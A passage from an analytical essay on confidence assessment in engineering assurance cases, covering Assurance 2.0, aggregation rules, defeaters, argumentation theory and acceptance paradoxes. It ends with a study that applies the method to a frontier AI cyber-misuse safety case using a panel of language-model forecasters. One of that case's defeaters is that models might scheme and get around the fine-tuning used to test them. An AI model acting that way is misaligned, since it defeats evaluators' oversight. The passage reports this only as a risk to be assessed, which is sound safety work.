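Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numerical stage to reveal subclaims that people have accepted with less certainty than the others. Assessors can identify these subclaims by looking at each one's own number, but not from the number for the top claim. The old product or sum-of-doubts rule is therefore still useful here as a warning.

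Splitting a subclaim causes trouble in the same way. If the two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 80%, both plausibly accepted, the mean is 87.5%. Replacing the first with ten at 95% gives

$$\frac{10 \times 0.95 + 0.80}{11} \approx 0.936,$$

or 93.6%. Both arguments could be sound, so the logical check has no reason to object to either.

The comparison with a test campaign doesn't help here, because splitting a campaign divides the evidence for one claim, whereas redrawing the hazards divides the claim itself. If we are 95% confident that ten hazards are all gone, we must be at least 95% confident about each one. If the hazards are independent, we need about 99.5% confidence in each. Confidence in each part therefore goes up when a claim is divided, which makes the distortion worse.

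Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer in their own partition rule, with its weights for each part's share of the risk, although they don't use it in this reply. If the original subclaims each cover half the risk, then each of the ten new ones covers a twentieth, and

$$10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.875.$$

The result is 87.5%, as before. The distortion came from equal weights, which reduced the weaker part's share of the score from a half to an eleventh only because somebody rewrote the other part. Graydon and Holloway noticed that the published examples used equal weights whenever they gave weights for an argument over hazards.

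The table compares the rules for both ways of assessing the ten new subclaims.

| Rule | Two subclaims, 95% and 80% | Ten at 95%, one at 80% | Ten at 99.5%, one at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.5% | 93.6% | 97.7% |
| Fixed risk weights | 87.5% | 87.5% | 89.7% |
| Product | 76.0% | 47.9% | 76.0% |

Fixed weights give a stable answer if each percentage means the share of that part's risk that the developers have removed, because dividing a region does not change the average share. The product gives a stable answer if each percentage is the probability that a whole subclaim is true and assessors revise the probabilities properly when the subclaim is split. An assessor who copies 95% into ten boxes gets a product of 47.9%. Low results from Cyra and Górski's method can likewise come from unrevised percentages rather than from the formula.

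The reply about the hazard list does better, mostly because of the formula. An assessor might accept the list at either 85% or 99.9% confidence, so the logical check doesn't distinguish between them. Multiplication gives 76.5% and 89.9%, so the result rises with confidence in the list, as it should. The 0.09% in the last row is harder to interpret, because the calculation counts S as unsafe whenever the list is incomplete. If half of all systems with incomplete lists were safe from the missing hazards anyway, the probability that S is safe would be about 45%. The product therefore shows how much confidence this argument can justify, and doesn't imply a 99.91% chance that S is dangerous.

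### Sorting the counterexamples

| Counterexample | Does separating the stages answer it? | What else would? |
|---|---|---|
| A worthless proof or contradictory history among good evidence | Yes, if somebody notices the problem | Nothing more is needed |
| An accepted but weaker subclaim among strong ones | No | A product, or a look at the lowest value |
| Redrawn hazards | No | Fixed risk weights |
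| Almost no confidence in the hazard list | Yes | Multiplying by the sideclaim |
| Moderate confidence in the hazard list | No | Multiplying by the sideclaim |
| Frequencies separated from severities | No | Keeping each pair together |
| Well-documented incompetence | Partly | Asking what the records show |

Assurance 2.0 only partly answers the counterexample in the last row. It makes people justify the step from "there are records about the engineers' competence" to "the engineers are competent". Anyone who reads the records would see that the step fails, but someone who only confirms that the records exist could still approve it.

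Separating the stages is one way to deal with the worthless proof, but reviewers would also reject the damaged cases if they followed Ayoub and colleagues' advice to check decisive premises before calculating. Assurance 2.0 makes this check compulsory, which is safer than relying on reviewers to remember it.

The new rules improve the formulas, but they still depend on experts to judge how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for this information. Fixed weights also require somebody to decide what share of the risk belongs to each hazard. A team that wanted a higher score could give more weight to the hazards it had handled well.

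Graydon and Holloway propose three ways to find out whether a method deserves trust:

- Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. This is necessary but not enough, since a method that always answered "medium" would pass.
- Different acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results.
- Over many systems, higher confidence should go with fewer accidents. This is the most convincing test and the hardest to run, because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential.

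Bloomfield and Rushby support their 2025 rules with derivations and worked examples, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found insufficient for the earlier methods. The split that raises the result from 87.5% to 93.6% would fail the second test if analysts chose equal weights, which the rules permit. A team that uses the numbers only to compare arguments might not need them to predict accidents, but it does need them to pass the first two tests. Otherwise, one argument could score higher than another just because its author divided the hazards more finely.

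## Whether counterevidence must be settled before the argument is scored

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to Graydon and Holloway depends on a failed test stopping the assessment before anyone calculates a score. But Bloomfield and Rushby have not always described the order of assessment the same way. Defenders of integrated assessment also doubt that people can settle every objection before they have to decide.

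### Two statements of the order

Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report gives two different orders for the assessment. The overview puts the logical check first, the search for defeaters second and the numerical estimates last. In the later comparison with belief functions, assessors resolve the defeaters first, then check soundness, and then estimate strength. Their 2022 paper allowed the logical check and the search for defeaters in either order.

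Each order has an advantage. Checking the structure first saves work, since nobody needs to investigate an objection to a branch that doesn't connect to the top claim. Resolving objections first removes contradictory premises, which in ordinary logic can prove any conclusion. Suppose the case for System S contains both "the safeguard works", from laboratory tests, and "the safeguard does not work", from a failure in use. If the safeguard works, then "the safeguard works or S is safe" is true. Since the safeguard also does not work, S must be safe. The same steps would prove that S is unsafe.

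Bloomfield and Rushby resolve most of the conflict in their 2024 paper. Developers and assessors may both explore the positive and negative sides of a case at the same time. By the final verdict, people must have dismissed or accepted every defeater, and the argument must be sound. Until then, teams can arrange the work as they like.

The first two stages would be hard to run strictly one after the other anyway. Assessors record doubts about soundness as defeaters, so checking soundness produces new objections. Resolving an objection can also change the argument. When the developers of System S add the battery fire to their hazard list, somebody has to check the enlarged argument, and a reviewer might object to the new subclaim. Completing each stage only once, in either order, would leave something unchecked, so the team has to repeat both until it finds nothing new.

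Bloomfield and colleagues write that confidence assessments strictly apply only to cases with no open objections, but they let teams calculate approximate values earlier to estimate progress and decide what to work on next. Where evidence is missing, a team can insert a temporary assumption to see whether the argument above it would hold. Teams also need some idea of how important each defeater is to decide which to investigate first.

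Assessors may also have to reopen the logical assessment after calculating the final numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention assumptions about failures that assessors first treat as true but later find need a probability. Suppose the argument for S assumes that no more than one of its ten sensors will fail during a mission. If each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, two or more will fail in about one mission in 230. This calculation gives assessors a reason to question an assumption that had already passed the logical check.

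So the rule allows early numbers and second thoughts. It does not allow a high score to make up for an open objection.

### One fatal objection against nine good items

An objection acts as a veto if it blocks the claim no matter how much support the claim has, whereas under compensation, strong support elsewhere can outweigh the objection.

Nine items of evidence support the claim that S is safe, and assessors score each at 95%. A reviewer objects that the safeguard against hazard B fails in freezing weather. If the reviewer is right, S is unsafe; if not, the assessors would be 95% confident that it is safe. The average in the table below includes the objection as a tenth item, scored by the chance that the objection is wrong. The next column multiplies that chance by 95%.

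| Chance that the objection is right | Average of the ten items | Confidence that S is safe | Staged verdict while the objection is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.5% | 0% | unsupported |
| 20% | 93.5% | 76% | unsupported |
| 1% | 95.4% | 94% | unsupported |

The best argument for settling objections before scoring is that averaging gives S a score of 85.5% even when everybody knows that S is unsafe. If the pass mark were 80%, S would pass, because six good items would outweigh a proven fatal objection.

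But the third column shows that a calculation can also preserve a veto. Multiplication does this, and so does Cyra and Górski's formula for steps in which one false subclaim makes the parent claim false. The argument is therefore against compensation, not against using numbers. A practical advantage of staged assessment is that the veto works even if nobody has chosen the right formula. Its drawback, shown in the last column, is that a 1% suspicion and a proven fault get the same result.

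Compensation is reasonable for some objections. If a reviewer shows that one of nine independent test reports is out of date, the other eight still support the claim. Under either approach, someone has to judge whether an objection defeats the claim or only removes part of its support.

### When the evidence stays mixed

Sometimes nobody can settle an objection by the time a decision is due. Suppose a safeguard passes every laboratory test but fails once in use, and the engineers cannot reproduce the failure. They can't refute the objection, and they don't know what to repair. To accept it as a residual concern, they would have to show that the risk is low enough, which is difficult without knowing the cause, so the claim about the safeguard stays unsupported.

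Settling counterevidence before scoring the argument seems right for a new system, because an unexplained failure of a safeguard is a good reason to wait. It is less helpful when waiting is also dangerous. A hospital whose ventilators have an unexplained fault may have no others. Its staff need to know whether the fault is likely to affect one patient in ten or one in a million, and they can't learn that from a verdict of "unsupported".

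Herd and Heinemann describe qualitative defeaters as either refuting their target or leaving it unchanged. Assurance 2.0 has a third value, "unsupported", but it doesn't show how likely an open objection is to be right. The degrees of credibility in *Certus* do show this, and even a defeater with very high confidence is only likely to be true.

Bloomfield has also worked on a method that lies between the two positions. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), he and his colleagues have assessors evaluate undercutting defeaters to estimate the additional doubt they cast on the claim. People then add new claims and evidence to the case as they address the defeaters. The estimate describes the case in its current state, even if that work is unfinished.

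Settling an objection can also discard information. Suppose developers refute ten serious objections and are 97% confident in each refutation. If the errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one objection was right. The diagram still shows ten refuted defeaters and a true top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors estimate a probability for a concern that the developers have accepted, but their rules treat a refuted defeater as if nobody had raised it.

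They could reply that 97% is not good enough for an indefeasible refutation. If nobody can do better, assessors should carry the remaining doubt into the numerical stage. For example, if there is still a 3% chance that S's battery could cause a fire that the hazard list doesn't cover, nobody should be more than 97% confident that the list is complete.

A deadline adds to the pressure to label a defeater "refuted" or "accepted", because only those labels let the project continue. Gohar and colleagues consider a written rationale especially important when a team dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can audit the reasoning. Their cards also record the assumptions behind the judgement, and reviewers can reopen it if those assumptions stop being true.

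The same pressure exists in integrated assessment. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. For example, a team could lower a defeater's credibility from 40% to 5%. That may be harder to challenge than a false refutation, because a reviewer can ask for the evidence that the battery does not burn, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that the credibility should have been 15% instead of 5%.

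### Arguments that attack each other

Formal argumentation can evaluate arguments and objections together without probabilities. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. *Preferred extensions as stable models* (2008) draws this as a graph with an arrow for each attack, and notes that deciding which arguments to accept requires a rule in addition to the attacks.

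One such rule constructs the "grounded extension", a set of arguments that a cautious person should accept. A set defends an argument if it attacks every one of that argument's attackers. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives the construction:

$$G_0 = \text{the unattacked arguments}, \qquad G_{i+1} = \text{the arguments that } G_i \text{ defends}.$$

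The grounded extension consists of everything in any of these sets. It always exists, and there is only one.

Take three arguments from the dispute about System S:

- *a*: The hazard list is complete.
- *b*: A battery fire could cause harm that the list does not cover.
- *c*: No battery fire could cause such harm.

Here *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. In ordinary language *b* and *c* contradict each other, but the example counts only the attack from *c*. Nothing attacks *c*, so *G*₀ contains only *c*. Since *c* attacks *a*'s only attacker, it defends *a*, and *G*₁ contains *a* and *c*. The construction stops there because nothing defends *b* against *c*. The labels are "in" for *a* and *c* and "out" for *b*. Without *c*, *b* would be in and *a* would be out.

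*Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) also uses a third label, "undecided". If the laboratory tests and the failure in use attack each other, and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension contains neither, and both are undecided.

The labels resemble the three values in Assurance 2.0, but the results for *a* often differ. The second and later rows of the table apply when *a* has good evidence of its own.

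| Situation | Dung's framework | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* has no evidence, and nobody objects | in | unsupported |
| *a* has good evidence, and nobody objects | in | true |
| Somebody raises *b* | out | unsupported |
| Somebody answers with *c* but offers no support for it | in | unsupported |
| The developers establish *c* as an ordinary defeater | in | unsupported |
| The developers establish *c* as an exact defeater | in | true |

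In Dung's framework, the last unanswered argument in a chain is accepted even if it has no evidence. The developers could defend their hazard list just by asserting that the battery is harmless. Assurance 2.0 requires them to prove it, which is a much better default for safety. Users of Dung's framework could get closer to this by admitting only arguments that already have support, but they would have to judge that support outside the framework.

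In the fifth row, Dung's rule gives a more natural answer than Assurance 2.0, which lets only an exact defeater remove *b*.

### Adding support and degrees

*Evidential-Based Higher-Order Set Argumentation Framework* (2026) extends Dung's framework to represent three things that the original cannot: support, attacks on relations between arguments, and attacks by several arguments acting together. All three occur in assurance cases. For example, an undercutting defeater attacks the link between evidence and a claim, and two sensor failures that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. The extended framework gives the same results as Dung's when there are no support relations, every attack runs from one argument to another, and every argument is "prima facie", meaning that it needs no support.

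Graded versions replace the labels with a strength between 0 and 1. In one of them, known as DF-QuAD, each argument has a base score *v*, its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. The formula first combines the strengths of its attackers, and separately those of its supporters:

$$t = 1 - \prod_i (1 - t_i), \qquad s = 1 - \prod_j (1 - s_j).$$

Here *t* is the total attack and *s* the total support. The final strength is

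$$v - v(t - s) \ \text{ if } t \geq s, \qquad v + (1 - v)(s - t) \ \text{ if } s > t.$$

Suppose the base scores of *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. Nothing attacks *c*, so it keeps its 0.7. The strength of *b* falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18, and *a* ends at 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.18 ≈ 0.74. Without *c*, *a* would have ended at 0.36. The reply *c* restores most of the strength *a* would have lost, but not all of it, which seems right since *c* is itself uncertain.

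This formula also brings back compensation. If the nine items are again at 0.95 and the objection about freezing weather has the maximum strength of 1, the total support is 1 − 0.05⁹, which is almost exactly 1, so support and attack cancel out. If the claim that S is safe had a base score of 0.9, it stays at 0.9, the same score it would have if nobody had discovered the fault. In Dung's original framework, by contrast, one accepted attacker is enough to defeat a claim. Assessors who use the graded version would have to deal with fatal objections separately, as they would with an average.

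### Why Assurance 2.0 does not use these logics

In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby expected "productive interaction" between Assurance 2.0 and tools for formal argumentation. Four years later, Bloomfield and colleagues considered defeasible reasoning and nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, for their rules on defeaters, but decided against both. People use those methods to work out what they can conclude while premises conflict, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want the conflict resolved before anyone draws a final conclusion.

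The same reason applies to Dung's framework. If *b* defeats *a*, labelling *b* as accepted does little to help the developers, who still need to protect S against battery fires and correct the hazard list.

This disagreement is about purpose, since the two sides use closely related mathematics. Bloomfield and colleagues translate their rules into answer set programming, a nonmonotonic logic based on "stable models". *Preferred extensions as stable models* uses stable models to work out which arguments to accept in Dung's framework. The translation by Bloomfield and colleagues also processes the argument and its defeaters together, whereas their informal rules first ignore ordinary defeaters and then apply their effects.

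Their reason is convincing while the developers can still change the system or the case. It doesn't help the hospital with the faulty ventilators, where somebody has to act before the conflict is resolved. Dung's framework wouldn't help much either, because "undecided" is no more informative than "unsupported". A graded framework would produce numerical strengths, but these are not probabilities, so the staff could not use them to compare the risk of keeping the ventilators with the risk of removing them. To make that comparison, they need a rough estimate of how often the fault occurs and how much harm it does, even while the objection is still open.

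## Whether a claim can be accepted as true and still be given a probability

Assessors who use Assurance 2.0 accept every claim in a sound argument as true, then give many of those claims probabilities such as 95%. A 5% doubt may hardly matter for a single claim, but over a whole case such doubts can add up until it is more likely than not that at least one premise is false.

### How the difficulty arises

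Three statements each seem reasonable:

1. Assessors may accept a claim once its support passes some level short of certainty.
2. Assessors who accept several claims may accept that all of them are true.
3. Assessors should not accept something that is probably false.

The first statement resembles what the philosopher Richard Foley calls the Lockean thesis. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) states it as the principle that it is rational to believe a statement if its probability exceeds a certain threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby require the weight of the evidence to cross "some threshold", which they leave assessors to choose, but they don't set a threshold for probability. The second statement describes how the logical check works, since the check joins the subclaims with "and".

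If assessors are 95% confident in each of 20 independent claims, the probability that all 20 are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

For 100 independent claims at 99%, the probability that all are true is 37%. Under the first two statements, assessors can therefore accept something that they must reject under the third. If the 20 claims depend on each other, the probability that all are true could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

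Bloomfield and Rushby show how quickly this happens in a tree of claims. Each step in their example has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and confidence in every item at the bottom is 99%. Under the product rule, confidence falls to 96% one level up, then to 85%, 52% and 7% over the next three levels.

Joining certain statements always gives a certain result, but *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) points out that joining uncertain statements generally gives a less certain one. Unlike the numerical stage, the logical check treats accepted claims as if they were certain.

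### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described an extreme version of the problem, known as the lottery paradox, in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and we accept any statement that is more than 99% likely. We accept that ticket 1 will lose, because that is 99.9% likely, and we accept the same about every other ticket. If we may combine these statements, we must also accept that no ticket will win, although we know that one will.

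A higher threshold doesn't help. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) explains that a large enough lottery causes the same problem for any threshold below certainty. Two million tickets are enough for a threshold of 99.9999%.

David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is closer to an assurance case. An author has checked every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake, because long books almost always do. The author seems justified in believing each statement and also in believing that at least one of them is false. The developers of System S could likewise accept every claim in their safety case and honestly say that the case probably contains a mistake.

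John Pollock would refuse to accept that any particular lottery ticket will lose. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) notes that the same policy would leave Makinson's author unable to believe anything in the book. According to the paper, Pollock treats the two cases differently because each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win, whereas one correct statement in a book does not make the others more likely to be wrong. *Probabilistic Acceptance* disputes this distinction because in many real lotteries the tickets win or lose independently, and the paradox still arises.

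According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, David Poole showed that every theory has to give up some attractive principle, such as the principle that accepted statements can be joined into a single accepted statement. If assessors give up that one, their verdict can depend on how a case is worded. Suppose the threshold for acceptance is 90%, and assessors are 93% confident that hazard A is gone and, independently, 93% confident that hazard B is gone. They would accept both claims if the developers wrote them separately, but reject the single claim "A and B are gone", because their confidence in it would be only about 86%.

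*Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) suggests that anyone relying on an argument should be willing to accept all its premises together, as well as each one separately. This would prevent the problem in S's safety case. It would also make a calculated probability part of the test for accepting the argument, which is not how Assurance 2.0 uses its numbers.

### Acceptance without a probability threshold

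A defender of Assurance 2.0 can reply that acceptance depends on indefeasibility, which means that no credible new information would change the judgement. This explains why "Ticket 1 will lose" can't be accepted in the lottery example even though it is 99.9% likely, since the result of the draw could overturn it.

The reply is harder to apply to the sideclaim that S's hazard list is complete. At 60% confidence, it seems clear that assessors should not accept the sideclaim, because a further search might well find another hazard. At 95%, whether they should accept it depends on the source of the doubt. If the remaining 5% comes from a specific worry about old battery cells, which a week of tests could settle, assessors should wait for the tests. If it only reflects that competent teams occasionally miss something, there may be nothing left to investigate, and assessors could reasonably accept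 the sideclaim.

At 80%, even a general doubt is a problem, because if one in five such lists leaves out a hazard, discovering a missing one is surely credible new information. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby apply their formula to a hazard list at 85% without suggesting that assessors should have rejected it. They also write that a sideclaim at 0.01% "could not possibly be adjudged true". Probability therefore affects acceptance in their method, but they don't state how low it must be to rule acceptance out.

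They could also reply that the whole case has to be indefeasible, so assessors should not accept 20 premises that are probably not all true. This answer is good in principle, but Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors judge soundness one step at a time, and an assessor who does this might never ask how likely it is that all the premises are true together.

Another way to avoid a probability threshold is to measure how well the evidence justifies a claim. Among the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is one by Tomoji Shogenji:

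$$\text{Shogenji}(C,E) = 1 - \frac{\log P(C \mid E)}{\log P(C)}.$$

If two claims are independent, both before and after taking the evidence into account, and each scores above some threshold on this measure, then the claim that both are true also scores above it. Suppose evidence raises confidence in each of 20 such claims from 50% to 95%. Each claim scores 0.93, and so does the claim that all 20 are true. The evidence has raised the probability of the combined claim from about one in a million to 36%, but that claim is still probably false. Assessors can therefore safely use a justification measure to combine claims only if they don't need the combined claim to be probable.

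Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose written criteria instead. Assessors may call a claim true only if:

- the evidence consistently points the same way, there is enough of it, and people have looked for counterevidence;
- its interpretation is uncontroversial;
- its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified the evidence;
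- the methods behind it are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

Otherwise the claim is "uncertain", unless people can treat it as an assumption because they can reliably enforce it or notice if it stops being true. An uncertain sideclaim makes its parent claim uncertain too. In the example, the top claim is that a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs does as well as experts who inspect the structure in person. Experts might see more cracks in person than in photographs, so the claim stays uncertain.

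These criteria make it much easier to challenge an assessor's decision. A hazard list at 95% would fail if the figure came only from the developers' own engineer, without an independent check. But 20 claims could all pass and still leave a substantial chance that one of them is false. Hafver and colleagues warn against turning their rule into a calculation of probabilities, because the numbers could look more precise than the knowledge behind them. Their method therefore has no later stage for combining the doubts about individual claims.

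### Using the numbers as a warning

In Assurance 2.0, the numerical stage can show that assessors have accepted too many slightly doubtful claims. On this view, "accepted" means something like "good enough to use in the logical check", and a low number is a reason to look at the claims again. A claim can then be accepted and given a probability without contradiction, because assessors don't have to treat it as certain.

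For System S, suppose confidence that hazards A and B are both gone is 90%. Confidence of 60%, 80% or 95% in the sideclaim then gives 54%, 72% or 86% for the whole step, so a weak sideclaim visibly lowers the result. However, Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how low a result must be before assessors reopen the argument, so someone still has to decide whether 72%, say, is too low. An average over the subclaims could also hide the accumulated doubt.

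### Leitgeb's stability theory

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb offers a way to connect belief and probability without giving up the freedom to join beliefs. Leitgeb (2014), in *Lecture 3*, summarises it as the thesis that belief corresponds to a "stably high degree of belief". A rational person believes *X* if

$$P(X \mid Y) > r$$

for every possible piece of information *Y* that the person's beliefs do not already rule out. The cut-off *r* is at least one half. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, develops the theory, and Mierzewski (2018) describes the rule as a formal solution to the lottery paradox.

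In the lottery, the probability that ticket 1 loses is 99.9%, but it would drop to 50% if we learned that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The probability is high but not stable, so we should not believe that ticket 1 will lose.

The following applications to assurance cases are independent analysis. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that hazard A is gone, equally confident about hazard B, and consider these two claims and the sideclaim independent. If they distinguish every combination of true and false, they may accept all three claims exactly when the probability that all are true exceeds the cut-off:

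| Confidence in the sideclaim | All three claims are true | May accept all three, cut-off 50% | May accept all three, cut-off 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | yes | no |
| 80% | 72% | yes | no |
| 95% | 86% | yes | yes |

With the lower cut-off, even the sideclaim at 60% passes. The theory keeps beliefs consistent with each other, but someone still has to choose *r*.

The result also depends on how many claims assessors consider together. With a cut-off of 50%, they may accept a claim at 95% if they consider it alone. If they consider 20 independent claims at 95%, they may not accept any of them. They can't rule out that one is false, and learning that exactly one of two particular claims was false would reduce confidence in each of those to 50%. At 97% per claim, the probability that all 20 are true is 54%, so they may accept all of them. Accepting them all rules out the possibility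 that one is false, so the stability test no longer considers it. Assurance needs a stricter test, because people worry about discovering that a premise is false.

### What the remaining doubt does to a decision

Whatever assessors mean by "accepted", somebody who has to approve S needs to know what happens if the argument is wrong. The earlier formula for overall risk covers both possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is right (*P*ₒₖ). The risk of an accident is one in a million if it is right (*R*ₒₖ) and one in a hundred if it is wrong (*R*¬ₒₖ). Then

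$$R = 0.9 \times 0.000001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand. More than 99.9% of this comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If engineers made the system a thousand times safer in the situation where the argument is right, the total would hardly change. Raising confidence in the argument from 90% to 99% would reduce it to about one in 10,000.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific risk assessments, including those for particle physics experiments. Such an assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming that its main argument is correct. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider mostly reflects the chance that the collider's safety assessment is flawed. It also cites research that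 found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in two leading journals. That rate doesn't justify using 90% for *P*ₒₖ, because a statistical mistake may leave an article's conclusion intact.

A system can also be fairly safe even if the argument about it is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that aircraft control systems read their sensors many times a second, so they often correct the effects of a small fault within a few cycles. Redundant components can mask other faults. *R*¬ₒₖ may therefore be far below 1, but people must justify the value they choose without relying on the argument that might be wrong.

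The formula also suggests how to set a threshold. If *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest risk anyone is prepared to tolerate, and it lies between *R*ₒₖ and *R*¬ₒₖ, then

$$P_{ok} \geq \frac{R_{\neg ok} - R_{max}}{R_{\neg ok} - R_{ok}}.$$

With the risks above, a limit of one in a thousand requires 90% confidence in the argument, and a limit of one in 100,000 requires about 99.9%. If the sideclaim is the only source of doubt, 95% confidence in it is enough to meet the first limit, but 80% or 60% is not. If an error in the argument would raise the risk only to one in 50,000, a limit of one in 100,000 requires 53% confidence, so even 60% confidence in the sideclaim is enough. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* likewise proposes that the level required for acceptance should depend on what is at stake.

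So the people who decide how much risk is tolerable should set the threshold, preferably before they see the score. Engineers and assessors can then estimate the other values. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement" that explains their decision and relates the top claim to the criteria for deployment. That statement would be a natural place to record the threshold and who chose it.

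### One threshold at the end

Integrated assessment carries each claim's probability through the argument instead of accepting claims one at a time. A claim given a probability of 95% is never treated as certain, so the remaining doubt is included in the final figure. But approval is normally a yes-or-no decision, and a regulator who receives a final confidence of 86% still has to decide whether that is enough.

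Belief functions make this choice more complicated because they give a range. In the earlier example of Dempster's rule, the belief that the system was safe was 0.62 and the plausibility was 0.77. The system would fail a threshold of 0.7 applied to belief but pass the same threshold applied to plausibility. A cautious regulator would use belief, although the calculation doesn't require it.

The preface paradox can arise again when a regulator approves many systems. Bloomfield and Rushby consider ten types of aircraft, each with 90% confidence that it contains no fault capable of causing a critical failure. On average, one of the ten will have such a fault, and if the types are independent, there is a 35% chance that none does. The regulator could still reasonably approve all ten if flight tests gave enough confidence that any faulty type would rarely fail. But it should keep the power to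 ground aircraft, since it should expect to find a fault eventually.

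## What practitioners and reviews of real cases show

A confidence threshold only helps people who put a number on their confidence, and few practitioners do. For a 2025 journal article, Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had contributed to real assurance cases. They asked how the interviewees gain confidence in a case and what stops them from using the methods researchers have proposed, then coded the transcripts by theme.

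### How practitioners gain confidence

The most common methods were review by other people, searching for defeaters, and checklists. Only two of the 19 had used numerical methods on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no opinion or an unclear one.

The critics doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the information at the bottom of an argument to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully judge the probabilities involved. Practitioners also described obstacles to assessment methods in general, including the extra work, the lack of guidance and the subjectivity of the results.

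Most of the critics were judging methods they had never used on a real system. If only two of the 19 interviewees had tried numbers on one, at least 11 of the 13 critics had not. The interviews therefore show why these methods are unpopular, but not whether they work. The sample is also small. Thirteen out of 19 is 68%, but even if the sample were random, the share of critics in the profession could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 85%.

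At most two practitioners named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, and the same was true of Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory. Most practitioners read the argument and look for objections without calculating anything, which resembles the early stages of Assurance 2.0. But someone working through a checklist may never ask whether the subclaims imply the parent claim.

### Trying the numbers on an AI safety case

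*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025) tried a numerical assessment despite this scepticism. It applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a template safety case about cyber misuse, the use of an AI system to carry out cyberattacks. The template is an inability argument, which tries to show that a system isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk.

They worked on the part, used as an example earlier, about detecting a new kind of attack and taking the system offline within a week. Its seven components are the three subclaims, a sideclaim for each, and one more sideclaim that connects them. The finding that each component needs about 99.3% confidence for 95% overall comes from solving

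$$7p - 6 = 0.95 \quad \text{or} \quad p^7 = 0.95,$$

for the sum-of-doubts and product rules respectively, where *p* is the confidence in each component. The chain rule that Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend instead hardly lowers the requirement, because it also multiplies.

A figure like 99.3% is hard to justify. A test record can settle some claims in the template, such as whether the system scored below a certain baseline, but other claims are forecasts. For example, one of the seven components depends on whether executives would take a profitable system offline within a day.

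### A panel of language models

For forecasts like this, the researchers replaced human experts with language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their version has four steps:

1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each receive one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. Each copy estimates the probability of an event.
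2. The software calculates the average and the spread of the estimates. It stops if their standard deviation is below 10 percentage points.
3. Otherwise, every copy sees the results and estimates again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average. The copies that changed their estimates least between rounds count the most.

The last step is questionable, because a forecaster can be consistent by ignoring everyone else.

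The researchers validated the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had all appeared after 1 December 2023 and had known answers, while the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened, even though the human forecasts could be more than six months more recent. The panel also tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

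A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example by answering "40%" every time when 40 of the 100 events happened. The researchers found that the panel avoided extreme probabilities, so this is a real concern. Metaculus questions also differ from the questions in a safety case. Each has a date on which everyone learns the answer, but a defeater like "aggregated scores miss real capabilities" may never have one.

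The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be right. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that models might scheme and get around the fine-tuning used to test them. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 points.

The researchers present this consistency as an advantage over human experts. It satisfies the first of Graydon and Holloway's tests, that repeated assessments should agree, but agreement isn't enough, because fifty copies of one model learned from the same data and may share the same mistakes. Some of the defeaters are also too vague to have a clear probability. One is that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed", which is almost certainly true of some attacks, so it's unclear what the panel's 69% refers to.

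If the eight estimates are accurate and independent, there is about one chance in 3,700 that none of the defeaters is right. The researchers expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters before relying on the template, so this figure doesn't apply to a finished case. But it does mean that the order in which developers investigate the defeaters matters.

### Which objections to investigate first

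The researchers propose starting with defeaters that attack the reasoning, then those that would force the biggest changes to the argument or the system. This makes sense because a large change can make earlier work on the details useless. They rank the remaining defeaters with a score:

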